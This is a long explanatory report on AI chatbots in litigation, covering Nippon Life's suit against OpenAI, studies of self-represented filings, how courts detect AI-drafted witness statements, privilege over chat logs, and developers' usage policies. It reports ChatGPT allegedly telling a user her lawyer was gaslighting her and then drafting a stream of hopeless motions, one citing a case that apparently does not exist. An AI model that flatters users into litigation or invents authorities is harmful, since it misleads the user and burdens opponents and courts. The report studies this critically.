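Graciela Dela Torre had disability insurance with Nippon through her employer. She claimed in 2019 for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow, and Nippon paid until November 2021, when it decided she no longer met the policy's definition of disabled. She hired lawyers, sued and settled in January 2024. In return for a payment, she gave up all claims connected with the policy and agreed to have the case dismissed "with prejudice", which meant she could not sue over the same claim again.

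A year later she wrote to her lawyer, Kevin Probst, that the settlement rested on errors and omissions and that she wanted to reopen the case. Probst rejected this and reminded her that she had signed a release. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. According to Nippon, ChatGPT replied that he was, and that his letter had invalidated her feelings and dismissed her perspective. She fired her lawyers and asked ChatGPT how to undo the settlement.

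The result was a motion under Rule 60(b) of the federal civil rules, which lets a judge reopen a finished case for a few specific reasons. She filed it on 22 January 2025, two days before the one-year limit on her main grounds ran out. One of those grounds was that her former lawyer, Probst, had pressured her into signing a blank signature page, but the part of the rule she relied on covers misconduct by an opposing party, not by a person's own lawyer. The judge denied the motion in February because "her second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit".

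Dela Torre filed 21 other motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements in that case. She also started a second lawsuit against two other companies and added Nippon to it in March 2025. By the time Nippon sued OpenAI, it had counted 44 motions, demands and similar papers in the second case and 14 requests for "judicial notice", which ask a judge to accept a fact without proof. (One document appears on both lists.) Nippon says ChatGPT wrote or helped write all of them. One paper cited *Carr v. Gateway*, a decision Nippon could not find. ChatGPT produced a summary of the case when Nippon asked about it.

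In another motion, Dela Torre demanded medical proof from Nippon's in-house lawyer, even though the court had already granted the lawyer more time after an accident. That lawyer's name is also on the complaint against OpenAI, so the account comes partly from someone Dela Torre had accused of lying.

Nippon has three legal theories, and each has an obvious difficulty.

| Legal theory | What Nippon alleges | Difficulty |
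|---|---|---|
| Tortious interference with a contract | OpenAI knew about the settlement through ChatGPT and induced Dela Torre to break it | By Nippon's own account, she wanted to reopen the case before she consulted ChatGPT |
| Abuse of process | OpenAI helped her use the courts to punish Nippon | OpenAI would have to have known what she was doing |
| Unlicensed practice of law | ChatGPT gave legal advice and drafted court papers without a licence | Illinois wrote the law in question for people |

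The company wants $300,000 for its legal costs and other losses, $10 million in punitive damages, and an order to stop OpenAI from practising law in Illinois.

According to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026), OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law. OpenAI described ChatGPT as a helpful tool that improves access to justice, but said it predicts text and cannot have the knowledge or intent that Nippon's claims require. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, thinks OpenAI is trying to benefit from two conflicting descriptions. They are easier to reconcile than Kalish suggests, since a book of legal forms can help people without intending anything.

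Nippon's better answer was that OpenAI itself is responsible for its product, chose how to train it and monitored users' chats. Nippon also pointed to a report in which OpenAI described its AI agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal during a hacking incident, which sounds more like intent than text prediction. But the judge would still need evidence that OpenAI wanted this settlement broken, or knew that its product was helping to break it. The case was still pending on 9 October 2026.

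### How agreement turns a grievance into a lawsuit

In a 1981 article, Felstiner, Abel and Sarat described how a dispute develops through "naming, blaming, claiming". A person recognises an injury, holds somebody responsible and demands a remedy. Most people stop before the last step because a friend disagrees, a lawyer advises against it or the paperwork is too much trouble.

An assistant can remove all these obstacles if it agrees too readily, a fault AI researchers call sycophancy. Dela Torre allegedly asked ChatGPT how her lawyer had treated her in the letter, not whether the letter was right about the law. A client is bound to be disappointed when a lawyer refuses to reopen a settlement, so it is easy to agree that the letter was dismissive. But if Nippon's account is accurate, ChatGPT's agreement discredited the one adviser who knew her case and had correctly told her that she couldn't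 reopen the case. ChatGPT could also draft the motion, so the paperwork was no longer an obstacle.

Someone who loses a case may keep making applications. The mother in *D (A Child)* argued that the absence of bias in the hearing transcript did not prove that the hearing was unbiased. A person who reasons this way can treat every ruling against them as more evidence of bias, and an AI assistant that tends to agree with its user will draft the next application.

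People pursued hopeless cases long before chatbots existed. But lawyers are sometimes wrong, and some pressure clients to settle, so an assistant that always sided with the lawyer would fail those clients. In Dela Torre's case, the assistant could have told her that the letter might feel cold but that a signed release normally ends a claim. If she really had signed a blank page, she had a reason to see a second lawyer.

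### Whether a chatbot can practise law

Every American state reserves some legal work for licensed lawyers, and doing that work without a licence is called the unauthorised practice of law. The Illinois Supreme Court has defined legal practice broadly, including preparing court papers and "all advice to clients" in legal matters. People may represent themselves, but Kalish notes that a friend who gave Dela Torre the same help that ChatGPT did would clearly have broken the law.

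A 19th-century Illinois statute forbids practising law without a licence, and another, from 1917, forbids corporations to provide legal services. The second seems to fit OpenAI better, but Nippon sued only under the first.

The older law's purpose also makes it awkward for an opponent to use. In 1841 the Illinois Supreme Court explained that the licensing rule protected litigants from the "ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". Dela Torre is the person the rule would protect, and she has not complained. She told a court that ChatGPT was "a tool specifically designed to help individuals like [her]". Protecting clients may not have been the only motive for the 1917 law, because by then lawyers faced competition from companies that did legal work without them.

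Courts have long had to distinguish legal information from legal advice. New York's highest court decided in 1967 that a man could sell a book of forms and instructions for avoiding probate without practising law, because he was not advising any particular reader. A chatbot is harder to classify because it is a mass-market product like the book, but it answers one person's questions about her own case. If judges treat all such answers as legal practice, they will have to explain what people who can't afford a lawyer should use instead. In *Johnson v. Avery*, the US Supreme Court asked Tennessee much the same question about prisoners.

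New York legislators have taken a narrower approach. When Nippon sued in March 2026, they were advancing a bill to bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and to let affected users sue, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. Such a law probably wouldn't have helped Nippon, which was not the user and does not allege that ChatGPT claimed to have a licence.

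### More lawsuits with similar results

For about twenty years, roughly 11% of civil cases in American federal courts, excluding those brought by prisoners, involved someone without a lawyer. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that this share reached 16.8% in the 2025 financial year, as the number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490. Nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs rather than defendants. It was greatest in areas such as civil rights and foreclosure, where much of the early work is giving a clear account of the facts, and there was hardly any in patent cases.

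The cases also produced more paperwork. By the second quarter of 2025, the average self-represented case had 23.3 docket entries (filings, orders and similar events) in its first six months, up from 16.9. The average for cases with lawyers also rose, from 18.2 to 22.5.

Case outcomes changed much less. Among self-represented cases that ended within six months, judges dismissed 63%, compared with 60% before ChatGPT's release. Settlements rose from about 20% to 23%, while clear losses fell from 19% to 13%. Clear wins stayed below 1%.

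Shah and Levy do not claim to have proved that AI caused the increase. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that they gave too little attention to other explanations. Household debt was growing, and people who can't pay their credit card bills are unlikely to be able to afford a lawyer. The largest annual jump came in 2025, when the federal government was also dropping consumer and civil rights enforcement, which left more people to sue on their own. The response also points out that self-represented filings rose by 42% between 2008 and 2012, long before ChatGPT.

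Shah and Levy ran an AI detector on 1,600 complaints, some of them by lawyers. It flagged only one of the 800 from before 2023, 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. The pre-2023 complaints are a fair test of false alarms on legal documents, so the Georgetown critic is less convincing in objecting that nobody had tested the detector on legal writing. AI use in complaints has clearly grown, though this doesn't show how many people would have stayed out of court without AI.

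*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examines whether AI-style complaints do better. It scored complaints by self-represented litigants on three features of AI writing: even sentence lengths, typical AI vocabulary and a wide range of words. The table compares high-scoring complaints with the rest. It covers civil rights and certain other statutory cases filed after ChatGPT's release, and excludes complaints on standard court forms.

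| | AI-style complaints | Other complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Plaintiff's first case in the sample | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Dismissed | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Plaintiff won, among clear judgments | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The difference in wins is not statistically significant and rests on three AI-style victories out of 47. The difference in dismissals is significant, but AI may not have caused it. People with weaker claims may be more likely to use a chatbot because no lawyer will take their case. Many recent cases were also still open, and the scoring inevitably counts some people who wrote without help as AI users. Even so, the extra citations brought no visible advantage.

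AI may be at least as common in state courts, which handle most American lawsuits. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI in more than a third of the civil suits, excluding debt collection cases, filed in San Francisco and Santa Clara counties in 2026.

### Who gains and who pays

More plaintiffs mean more successes, even if each plaintiff's chances stay the same. In Shah and Levy's figures, settlements within six months rose from about 390 to more than 900 a quarter, while dismissals rose from about 1,200 to more than 2,500. Each additional settlement came with two to three additional dismissals. If AI caused most of the increase, several hundred more people a quarter are getting something from a federal lawsuit because of it. Some of them presumably had good claims, though defendants also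 settle weak ones to save legal fees.

Cohen-Sasson calls this "access to drafting", as distinct from access to a remedy, but accepts that being heard has value even for someone who loses. The new plaintiffs do not seem to be mainly the poorest, because the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9% as the number of self-represented plaintiffs grew.

Opponents have to pay to fight weak cases. Nippon says its bill is about $300,000, and mortgage companies complain of a wave of lawsuits with invented citations and discredited arguments, according to Spencer Lee (2026), in *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain*. Large companies can absorb such costs more easily than the father in *D (A Child)*, who needed three barristers in the Court of Appeal to restore findings he had already won. Judges who spend longer on hopeless motions also have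 less time for other litigants, though Shah and Levy found no slowdown in self-represented cases so far.

The response from Georgetown reasonably objects to describing people without lawyers as a "burden". Companies can use AI to file debt claims in bulk, often hoping that the defendant won't reply. If courts discouraged AI use only by people without lawyers, defendants would lose help with their answers while companies could keep using AI to file claims.

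The federal studies can't separate the effect of AI help from the kind of person who seeks it. A randomised trial could, and one from before chatbots is a useful model. Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy (2013) studied Massachusetts tenants facing eviction. They offered a randomly chosen group a lawyer for the whole case, while the others got only limited help, such as assistance with filling in forms. The tenants offered a lawyer were much more likely to keep their homes. The lawyers could negotiate, attend the hearing and advise tenants when to settle, so a chatbot that only drafts a complaint is closer to the limited help.

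## How courts find out that AI was used, and what records prove

Shah and Levy ran a detector over federal complaints to find out how common AI had become, so a few mistakes hardly mattered. A judge with one witness statement needs the result to be right for that statement, and also needs to know how AI was used. If one father lets an assistant fix his spelling and another lets it add a slammed door that never happened, both have used AI, but only the second has given false evidence.

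### Admissions and questions

Courts have often learned about AI use from the people who used it. Win admitted it in the dock when her own lawyer asked, and some courts now require a written disclosure. An admission proves that somebody used a tool but often doesn't show what the tool did, because "help with the grammar" can mean adding one comma or rewriting a paragraph.

The judge can then ask for details, though the answers may not help. In *M v F* [2026] EWFC 22 (B), the family case with the long questions about AI help, the process was still unclear at the end, according to julia507, who wrote before the full judgment came out. The witness may have been honest. In the experiment by Zindulka and colleagues, people often forgot within a week which ideas had come from a chatbot. A witness explaining a long statement months later may do no better, so vague answers are weak evidence of dishonesty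 and no evidence that the words are the witness's own.

Asking about the events works better than asking about the drafting. If a father's statement says he arrived at 6 pm, but he answers "well, about six, I think" when the judge asks how he knows, the judge learns that the statement was too confident, whoever edited it. Such questions require a hearing, which a Texas prisoner will not get if the parole board decides from the file.

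A witness at a deposition, the sworn questioning before trial, must answer without help. *Deponent's Use of A.I. to Answer Deposition Questions Barred* (Berman, 2026) describes *Jones v. Delta Air Lines*, in which a woman without a lawyer sued Delta for employment discrimination and used ChatGPT during her deposition. The court barred her from using it to answer questions and held that attorney-client privilege did not protect her use of it.

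### *Godwin v Godwin*

The High Court of Justice's *William Quentin Godwin v Jason Peter Godwin* (2026) shows how hard it can be to establish what ChatGPT did to a statement, even when the witnesses disclose that they used it. Michael Godwin, who had lived in the south of France for at least 30 years, died in a Leeds hospital in November 2025, aged 95. His son William wanted him cremated in England, but his other son, Jason, wanted him buried at Hargeville, a village west of Paris where Michael's former partner had reserved him a plot. Neither son had a lawyer, and the body had been in a mortuary for five months when Judge Klein heard the case in April 2026.

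A district judge had ordered the parties to prepare their witness statements under Practice Direction 57AC, the strict version of the own-words rule. The judge had warned that the court might exclude a statement that broke the order, or give it less weight. Jason and his former wife, Lucie Godwin, disclosed in their statements that they had received "limited assistance" from a "digital assistant" for grammar, spelling and "presentation". The assistant was ChatGPT. Both said they had written a first draft and uploaded it, and that ChatGPT had not added, removed or rearranged any words.

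Judge Klein could not be sure of this, for three reasons:

- He saw no good reason for them to have used ChatGPT. Both struck him as sophisticated people, Jason gave business presentations for a living, and a word processor could have checked their spelling.
- People don't normally call an AI tool a "digital assistant" when they speak, and Jason could not explain the phrase satisfactorily. ChatGPT might have supplied it, or Jason might have been trying to obscure his use of AI.
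- Nobody had given him the first drafts.

The missing drafts are the best of these reasons because without them, as the law firm CMS points out, the court could not confirm what the witnesses said. The claim itself was also strange. A program can correct spelling and punctuation without adding, removing or moving a word, but it can't fix much grammar that way, and it is hard to see how it would improve "presentation".

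The judge's point about their sophistication is weaker. Plenty of capable people paste documents into a chatbot to check them out of habit. The judge's reasoning would also give more latitude to a witness who writes badly, although ChatGPT would probably change that witness's draft more. Jason and Lucie Godwin both used the phrase, so one of them may have copied it from the other.

The judge admitted both statements but treated them with caution. He had other reasons to be cautious about Jason, including a secretly recorded phone call in which Jason had made unfounded claims to his confused father. The use of ChatGPT was the only reason he gave for being cautious about Lucie Godwin. He later declined to accept their evidence that Mr Godwin had often said he wanted to be buried in France, because nothing corroborated it.

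The judge ordered a Church of England burial in England, with William making the arrangements, because repatriation would have taken about five more weeks and hardly anyone would have visited a grave in Hargeville. The use of ChatGPT did not decide the case, but disclosing it did not help the two witnesses. If they had left it out, the judge might never have asked. Other witnesses may notice this and stay silent, which is a problem for a rule that relies on voluntary disclosure.

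### Judging by style

William had also produced a document of doubtful authorship, and Judge Klein had far less trouble with it. It was a letter to a French court, signed by Mr Godwin in hospital on 7 October 2025, arguing that the French courts had lost jurisdiction because he was now habitually resident in the United Kingdom. William first said that he was "present" when the letter was prepared. At the hearing he said that he had typed it as his father dictated it and had suggested perhaps three phrases.

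The judge was sure that William had composed the whole letter, and gave it no weight. Its language and argument were complex, but in a recording from six days earlier, Mr Godwin had struggled to express himself and had forgotten, within the hour, that he could not go home. The wording resembled William's own court papers, and the letter repeated an allegation about Jason's plans that William had made to his father in the recording.

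The judge made this finding without software. He could compare the letter with the supposed author's speech from the same week and with the writing of the person he suspected. He had no such comparison for Jason's statement, so he could say only what he could not rule out.

Without a comparison, style is a poor guide to whether AI was used. Judge Gilbert's test prompts in Win's case could show a resemblance but not where it came from. In Doughty Street Chambers' *The Dangers of Using AI to Assist with Witness Statements*, the barrister Matthew Lee increasingly doubts that people or technology can reliably tell whether AI helped with a legal document, and how much, unless there is an admission, a clear audit trail or an obvious sign. Lee worries that a ban nobody can enforce will produce side disputes about drafting that cost more than they are worth.

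Some signs of AI use are obvious even to a non-expert, such as when a writer accidentally leaves in the chatbot's closing offer to make the statement more persuasive.

### What the file can show

Word-processing files usually store the date they were created, the user name registered in the software and the total editing time. If a father's six-page statement has an editing time of four minutes, the text almost certainly came from somewhere else. The file data won't show whether he pasted it from a chatbot or from a long email he had sent to his sister. A printed or scanned copy doesn't include this data.

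File data is more useful when there is something to compare it with. In *Harris v. Adams*, the short editing time on the student's project looked suspicious because his classmates had taken much longer. Devices can hold much more information, but searching one is a drastic way to find out who wrote something. In *R v FGD*, the court learned of the AI documents only because it had ordered a download of the complainant's phone.

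### Detectors

A detector is a program that estimates the likelihood that a language model wrote a text. Early detectors relied largely on how predictable the wording was. People writing in a second language tend to use common words in common patterns, so their writing resembled AI text by this measure. In 2023, Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on essays that non-native speakers had written for an English exam. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged more than half of the essays as AI-written.

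That result is out of date because both the detectors and the chatbots have changed. Many newer detectors are trained on large collections of human and AI text and do not rely on predictability alone. The detector Shah and Levy used had a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% on 800 complaints from before 2023, though with a sample that size, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.7%.

Legal complaints are long and formal, though, and lawyers wrote some of them. A parole letter may fill half a page and come from someone who learned English in prison, so a low error rate on complaints doesn't guarantee a low one on letters. If a prisoner wrote a letter and a chatbot tidied it, neither "human" nor "AI" is the right label, and a detector's percentage doesn't show which sentences are his.

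Suppose a parole board receives 2,000 letters a year and runs every one through a detector. All the numbers here are invented. Only 100 of the letters involve AI, because most prisoners have no access to a chatbot. The detector catches 80% of the letters that involve AI. It wrongly flags 1% of unaided letters by native speakers and 10% of those by people writing in a second language.

| Letters | Number | Flagged |
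|---|---|---|
| Written with AI | 100 | 80 |
| Unaided, native speakers | 1,700 | 17 |
| Unaided, second language | 200 | 20 |
| Total | 2,000 | 117 |

Of the 117 prisoners whose letters the detector flags, 37, or nearly a third, wrote every word themselves. More than half of those 37 were writing in a second language, although second-language writers produced only about a tenth of the unaided letters. If the detector did as well on all letters as Shah and Levy's did on complaints, it would wrongly flag only two or three people. The board can't tell from the flags whether 37 of them are wrong or only two or three. To find out, it would have to test the detector on letters like the ones it receives, from prisoners it knows had no help.

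Even when a detector correctly flags a letter as AI-written, the board learns little about the prisoner's remorse. He may have told his sister everything by phone and asked her to have a chatbot organize it, or she may have asked the chatbot for a finished letter without asking him anything. The detector would flag both letters. A flag may justify asking the prisoner how he wrote the letter, but it is a bad reason to keep him in prison.

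### Watermarks

A company that runs a language model can build a hidden pattern, called a watermark, into the model's choice of words. In one common design, a secret key divides the possible next words into two halves at every step, and the model favours words from one half. Readers don't notice the pattern, but someone with the key can count how often the text uses words from the favoured half.

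Ordinary writing should use words from the favoured halves about half the time. If 130 out of 200 words come from those halves, the probability of that happening by chance is well under one in 10,000. For 26 words out of 40, which is the same proportion, the probability is about 4%. A court should not rely on a 4% result, and the father's account of his daughter coming out without a coat is even shorter than 40 words.

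On a long text, a watermark can be much stronger evidence than a detector's estimate, but a court needs the company's key or cooperation to check for one. A missing watermark doesn't prove that a person wrote the text, because it may come from a model that doesn't use watermarks. A watermark also can't show who supplied the facts. If the father dictated every detail and the assistant turned them into paragraphs, the watermark would be just as strong as if the assistant had invented the whole evening.

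### Whether the other side can demand the chats

Only the chat can show what the user asked for and which details came from the user and which from the AI. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that OpenAI retains tens of billions of ChatGPT logs in the ordinary course of business. In January 2026 a federal judge in New York upheld orders requiring OpenAI to give 20 million of these logs, with identifying details removed, to news organisations and other copyright claimants.

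Two American legal protections may prevent an opponent from obtaining a particular person's chats. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between clients and their lawyers for the purpose of legal advice. The work-product doctrine covers material that someone prepares for a lawsuit, so that each side can think about its case in private. In 2026, courts reached different conclusions about how these protections apply to chatbots, depending largely on whether the user had a lawyer.

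| Case | Who used the chatbot | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *United States v. Heppner*, February | A criminal defendant, without his lawyers' direction | No protection |
| *Warner v. Gilbarco*, February | A civil plaintiff without a lawyer | Protected |
| *Morgan v. V2X*, March | A civil plaintiff without a lawyer | Protected, but he had to name the tool |
| *Assini v. Hayward*, June | A civil defendant without a lawyer | Protected |
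| *Shealy v. Seaside*, June | The romantic partner of a plaintiff who had a lawyer | No protection |

*United States v. Heppner* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, concerned Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning that he was the target of an investigation, Heppner used Claude, Anthropic's assistant, to prepare reports outlining his possible defence. His lawyers had not suggested this, though he later shared the contents with them. FBI agents seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges when they searched his home in November 2025.

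Judge Jed Rakoff held that prosecutors could read Heppner's chats with Claude. Claude is not a lawyer, which was enough to defeat attorney-client privilege. Heppner also had no reasonable expectation of confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on users' chats and disclose data to third parties, including government regulators. The judge found it a closer question whether Heppner had been seeking legal advice. He noted that when the government asked Claude, it answered that it was not a lawyer and could not give formal legal advice. The work-product argument failed because Heppner had acted on his own initiative. The judge wrote that if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as their agent.

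Judge Rakoff announced this ruling in court on 10 February 2026. The same day, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti in Michigan decided *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026) the other way. Sohyon Warner was suing without a lawyer, and the defendants demanded every document about her use of AI in the case. Patti refused, mainly because they had asked after the deadline. He added that federal civil procedure protects material that a party prepares for litigation, whether or not the party is a lawyer. He said that sharing such material gives up the protection only if it goes to an opponent or is likely to reach one, and that chatbots "are tools, not persons".

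In the Colorado case *Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (2026), Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell explained why *Heppner* was different. It was a criminal case, whereas the civil rule expressly protects a party's own preparations. Heppner had also acted apart from his lawyers, while someone without a lawyer is both party and advocate. The judge rejected the idea that storing words with a company forfeits all privacy, because then everyone with a Gmail account would lose it. But Archie Morgan, who was suing his former employer, seemed to have put its confidential documents into an AI tool. The judge ordered him to name the tool and barred him from putting confidential material into mainstream chatbots.

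Roth and Wexler (2026), in *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis*, note that the employer had asked only for the tool's name, so the judge arguably did not need the wider remarks on protection to decide the case. They agree with those remarks and think *Heppner* was wrong. In their reading, privilege has long covered some conversations with non-lawyers, such as an interpreter the client brings along, if those conversations are necessary for getting legal advice. Chats that help a client organise facts for a meeting with a lawyer could qualify. They concede that Heppner might have lost under this test too. Their view of work product is easier to defend because the civil rule mentions the "party" before any lawyer, but at least one federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, has refused to protect material that clients prepare themselves.

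In *Assini v Hayward* (2026), a business dispute in a New York trial court, the plaintiffs subpoenaed the AI company itself. They wanted the prompts, uploads and outputs that John Recchio, who had no lawyer, had used for his filings, motions, sworn statements and communications, according to National Law Review's *New York Court Recognizes Work-Product Protection for AI Prompts and Outputs* (2026). On 4 June the judge quashed the subpoenas, holding that AI-assisted drafting can be protected as preparation for a case. Midpage's *AI on Trial in New York* adds that the judge pointed to Part 161, the state's new rule on AI, which had taken effect three days earlier.

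Protecting a litigant's strategy makes sense. If the father asks an assistant which of his arguments is weakest, his former partner's lawyer should not get to read the answer. The case for secrecy is weaker when the chat produced sworn evidence, because the other side can fairly ask where each fact came from. The subpoenas in *Assini* covered sworn statements along with everything else. The federal civil rules may allow this distinction, since an opponent can sometimes obtain a party's work product by showing a substantial need for it and no other reasonable way to get the equivalent. Someone could argue that only the chat shows whether a witness or a chatbot first mentioned the slammed door. Roth and Wexler caution that some courts give people without lawyers nearly absolute protection for their own thinking.

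Relatives who help may have no protection against having to hand over their AI records. Nixon Peabody's *Lessons from Shealy v. Seaside* (2026) describes a decision of 16 June in which a Massachusetts judge ordered the production of documents that a plaintiff's romantic partner had made with ChatGPT. The partner was not the plaintiff's representative, and no lawyer had directed the work. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it is hard on a partner who types for someone who can't. But the same reasoning could help a court find out whether someone was pressured into making a statement. If a man asks a chatbot to write his girlfriend's retraction, the chat is his, and he would struggle to claim that he was preparing her case.

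Criminal investigators can get chats more directly, with a warrant. Roth and Wexler report that in June 2026 a judge in the same New York district refused to block a warrant for another defendant's ChatGPT prompts. Privilege does not stop the seizure, though it can limit what investigators may read afterwards. If the father lived in the United States, his former partner's lawyer might not be able to get the chats he began for his custody case, but the police could seize them after the shove at the handover. He could not rely on any of these rulings in England.

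### What a drafting record can prove

A drafting record consists of the first draft, prompts, outputs and edits that show how a document was written. It can help clear the writer of an accusation or help prove one, and often it does both. The father's record might show that he wrote about his daughter crying without a coat before he opened any chatbot, which would rebut the claim that AI invented this detail. It might also show that he typed "make it stronger" that evening, and that the word "frightened" appeared only after the assistant asked whether she was.

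Four kinds of record are practical for someone without a lawyer.

| Record | What it shows best | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Saved first draft | Which facts and doubts he had put down before the AI edited them | Anything a chatbot suggested before he wrote it |
| Tracked changes | Every word that changed between versions | Why it changed, and whether he or the AI chose it |
| Exported chat log | Who first mentioned each detail, and how the questions were put | Other chats, and conversations with people |
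| Disclosure line | That he told the court about the AI | Whether his description is accurate |

For testimony, the saved first draft is the most useful record for the effort it takes. A judge can lay it beside the signed statement and see within minutes that "about six i think" became "approximately 6 pm". The draft is much stronger evidence if somebody else can confirm its date, for example because a father emailed it to his sister on the night of the handover he describes. Otherwise the judge has to trust that it came first. Tracked changes make the comparison quicker but add little if both versions survive.

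The chat log is the only record that can show a suggestive question, but it is also the riskiest to hand over. Under the reasoning in *Warner*, a litigant gives up work-product protection by showing the material to an opponent, and a father who attaches the helpful half of a conversation should expect a demand for the rest, which may include complaints about his daughter or questions about his drinking. A person who expects a court case should keep the log even if they don't file it, because courts can penalise the destruction of relevant evidence.

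Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports that an American federal judge treated the prompts an expert's team had used to choose documents for her as part of the basis for her opinions. The rules therefore required the team to disclose the prompts, but it couldn't do so fully because no complete record existed. Expert witnesses have disclosure duties that the father doesn't have, and they are paid to keep good files.

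A disclosure line by itself proves the least. Lucie Godwin disclosed "limited assistance" from a "digital assistant", which made the judge suspicious and gave him nothing to check. She could have written that she typed the first draft on a certain date and asked ChatGPT to correct the spelling and punctuation, and attached both versions. If her account of ChatGPT's part was true, the judge could have confirmed it quickly by comparing them.

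## How an assistant should handle a request

Court rules bind the person who signs a statement, not the program that helped draft it. The program's closest equivalent to such rules is its developer's published guidance. AI companies publish usage policies, which set out what customers may do with a product, and some also publish a longer description of how they want the model to behave. These documents cover tasks as different as writing recipes and computer code, so applying them to a witness statement takes some interpretation.

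### What the developers' usage policies allow

Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) have barred customers from building or offering tools that give other people "tailored advice that requires a license" without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. An earlier, broader version, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, ruled out the "provision" of such advice, which sounded as if a father could not ask ChatGPT about his own custody case. But in late 2025 OpenAI said that the model's behaviour had not changed, and its head of medical AI said ChatGPT could still help people understand complex legal topics, according to The Decoder. The new wording fits that position better, because a father who asks for himself isn't offering a tool to anyone.

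OpenAI also forbids automating high-stakes legal steps, including "submissions", without human review, but its policy doesn't specify who must do the review or how carefully. A father who reads his statement before filing it presumably meets the requirement, and a woman who reads a retraction with her partner standing behind her would seem to meet it too.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, as written, is stricter. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. It lists preparing legal documents for people to sign or file as a high-risk use. For such uses, a qualified person must review the AI's work before it reaches anyone who might rely on it, and those who receive it must know that AI was involved.

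This rule clearly covers a charity that uses Claude to draft statements for its clients. It is harder to apply to a father who uses Claude alone. Anthropic counts people who use its apps among the "users" the policy binds, but he can't arrange for someone to review an answer before he reads it. The rule is best read as covering people who prepare documents for somebody else, though the text doesn't make this clear. The company's 2025 *Usage policy update* had limited the high-risk rules to "consumer-facing" outputs, which left the same doubt.

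Anthropic's disclosure rule also protects the client, not the court. The charity must tell its client about the AI but need not name the model. If the client's case is before Judge Arteaga in Pennsylvania, the court filing must name the tool, so the charity could follow Anthropic's policy and still put its client in breach of a court order.

Bloomberg Government reports that Google, like OpenAI and Anthropic, uses disclaimers about legal advice to shift responsibility to users. Brenda Leong, a lawyer quoted there, thinks people bear some responsibility for understanding that AI is "definitely not your lawyer". That may be fair, but it doesn't help the father decide whether he can safely use the word "approximately" in a sworn statement.

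### How the companies want their models to behave

The Model Spec, OpenAI's (2025) document on model behaviour, says that on legal questions the model should offer information without the kind of definitive advice best left to a licensed professional, and add a short disclaimer. When a user asks it to transform a text, it should change only what the user asked it to change. In one example, a user wants type labels added to code that contains a bug, and the model leaves the bug alone but tells the user about it. An assistant should do the same when a father writes that he left work at six and also arrived at six, leaving both times in place and pointing out the conflict.

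The Spec generally favours attempting a task over asking questions first, unless a wrong guess would cause too much trouble or the request is too vague. Even a request for a Valentine's card is too vague, because a generic card is useless. In another example, which is closer to withdrawing an allegation, a user who is "quitting tomorrow" wants a resignation letter, and the model first mentions that the user has been saving for a house. Once the user understands the concern, the model should respect the decision.

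These are guidelines, the weakest level of instruction in the Spec, and the context of a conversation can override them. The rule against lying is stronger, but it is a default that a user can override with an explicit instruction, as in OpenAI's example of a satirical article with invented statistics. "Write that she slammed the door" is also an explicit instruction. A higher rule against helping to break the law should stop the model from obeying it, but only if the model recognises that the text is for a court, and if the father doesn't mention the judge, his request looks like one for a short story.

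The quoted guidance dates from October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later revisions. The December 2025 revision added principles for users aged 13 to 17. The August 2026 revision clarifies how a model should treat false or unsupported premises, which may help when a parent states a suspicion about the other parent as fact.

The principles in OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* include putting teenagers' safety first and encouraging "real-world support". When there is a credible risk, the model should encourage teenagers to involve parents, guardians and other trusted adults. This is good advice for a boy facing exclusion from school. But in a custody case the parents are the opposing parties, so a girl who wants to write to the judge needs a teacher or a Cafcass worker instead. OpenAI's wording allows this, but the model has to distinguish the two cases.

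Anthropic's equivalent document, *Claude's constitution*, argues that people must be able to trust what AIs tell them, as quoted in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* by the blogger thezvi. But in a witness statement, the father is speaking to the judge, who never sees what Claude told the father. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* mentions advice on hard trade-offs, such as balancing honesty with compassion and the protection of sensitive information. A frightened woman's retraction involves all three, and a general principle can't settle which should come first.

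Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as intended. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of tests OpenAI built to measure how well models follow the Spec. The Spec covers everything from conflicting instructions to tone, so a good overall score would be weak evidence of how a model handles one kind of legal document. The experiments on paraphrasing and leading questions are more relevant, though they used older models. *R v FGD* is one real example, if a chatbot did write the suggested answers found on the complainant's phone.

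### Five ways to respond

An assistant can refuse the request, write the whole document, only correct what the user has written, interview the user and arrange the answers, or explain the document and suggest a person who can help.

Refusing keeps invented facts out of court, but it leaves the father with a blank form while his former partner may have a solicitor. Writing the whole document is quickest, and for legal argument it is roughly what a solicitor does. For testimony it is the worst choice, because a model that has to produce a complete account will tend to invent the missing details.

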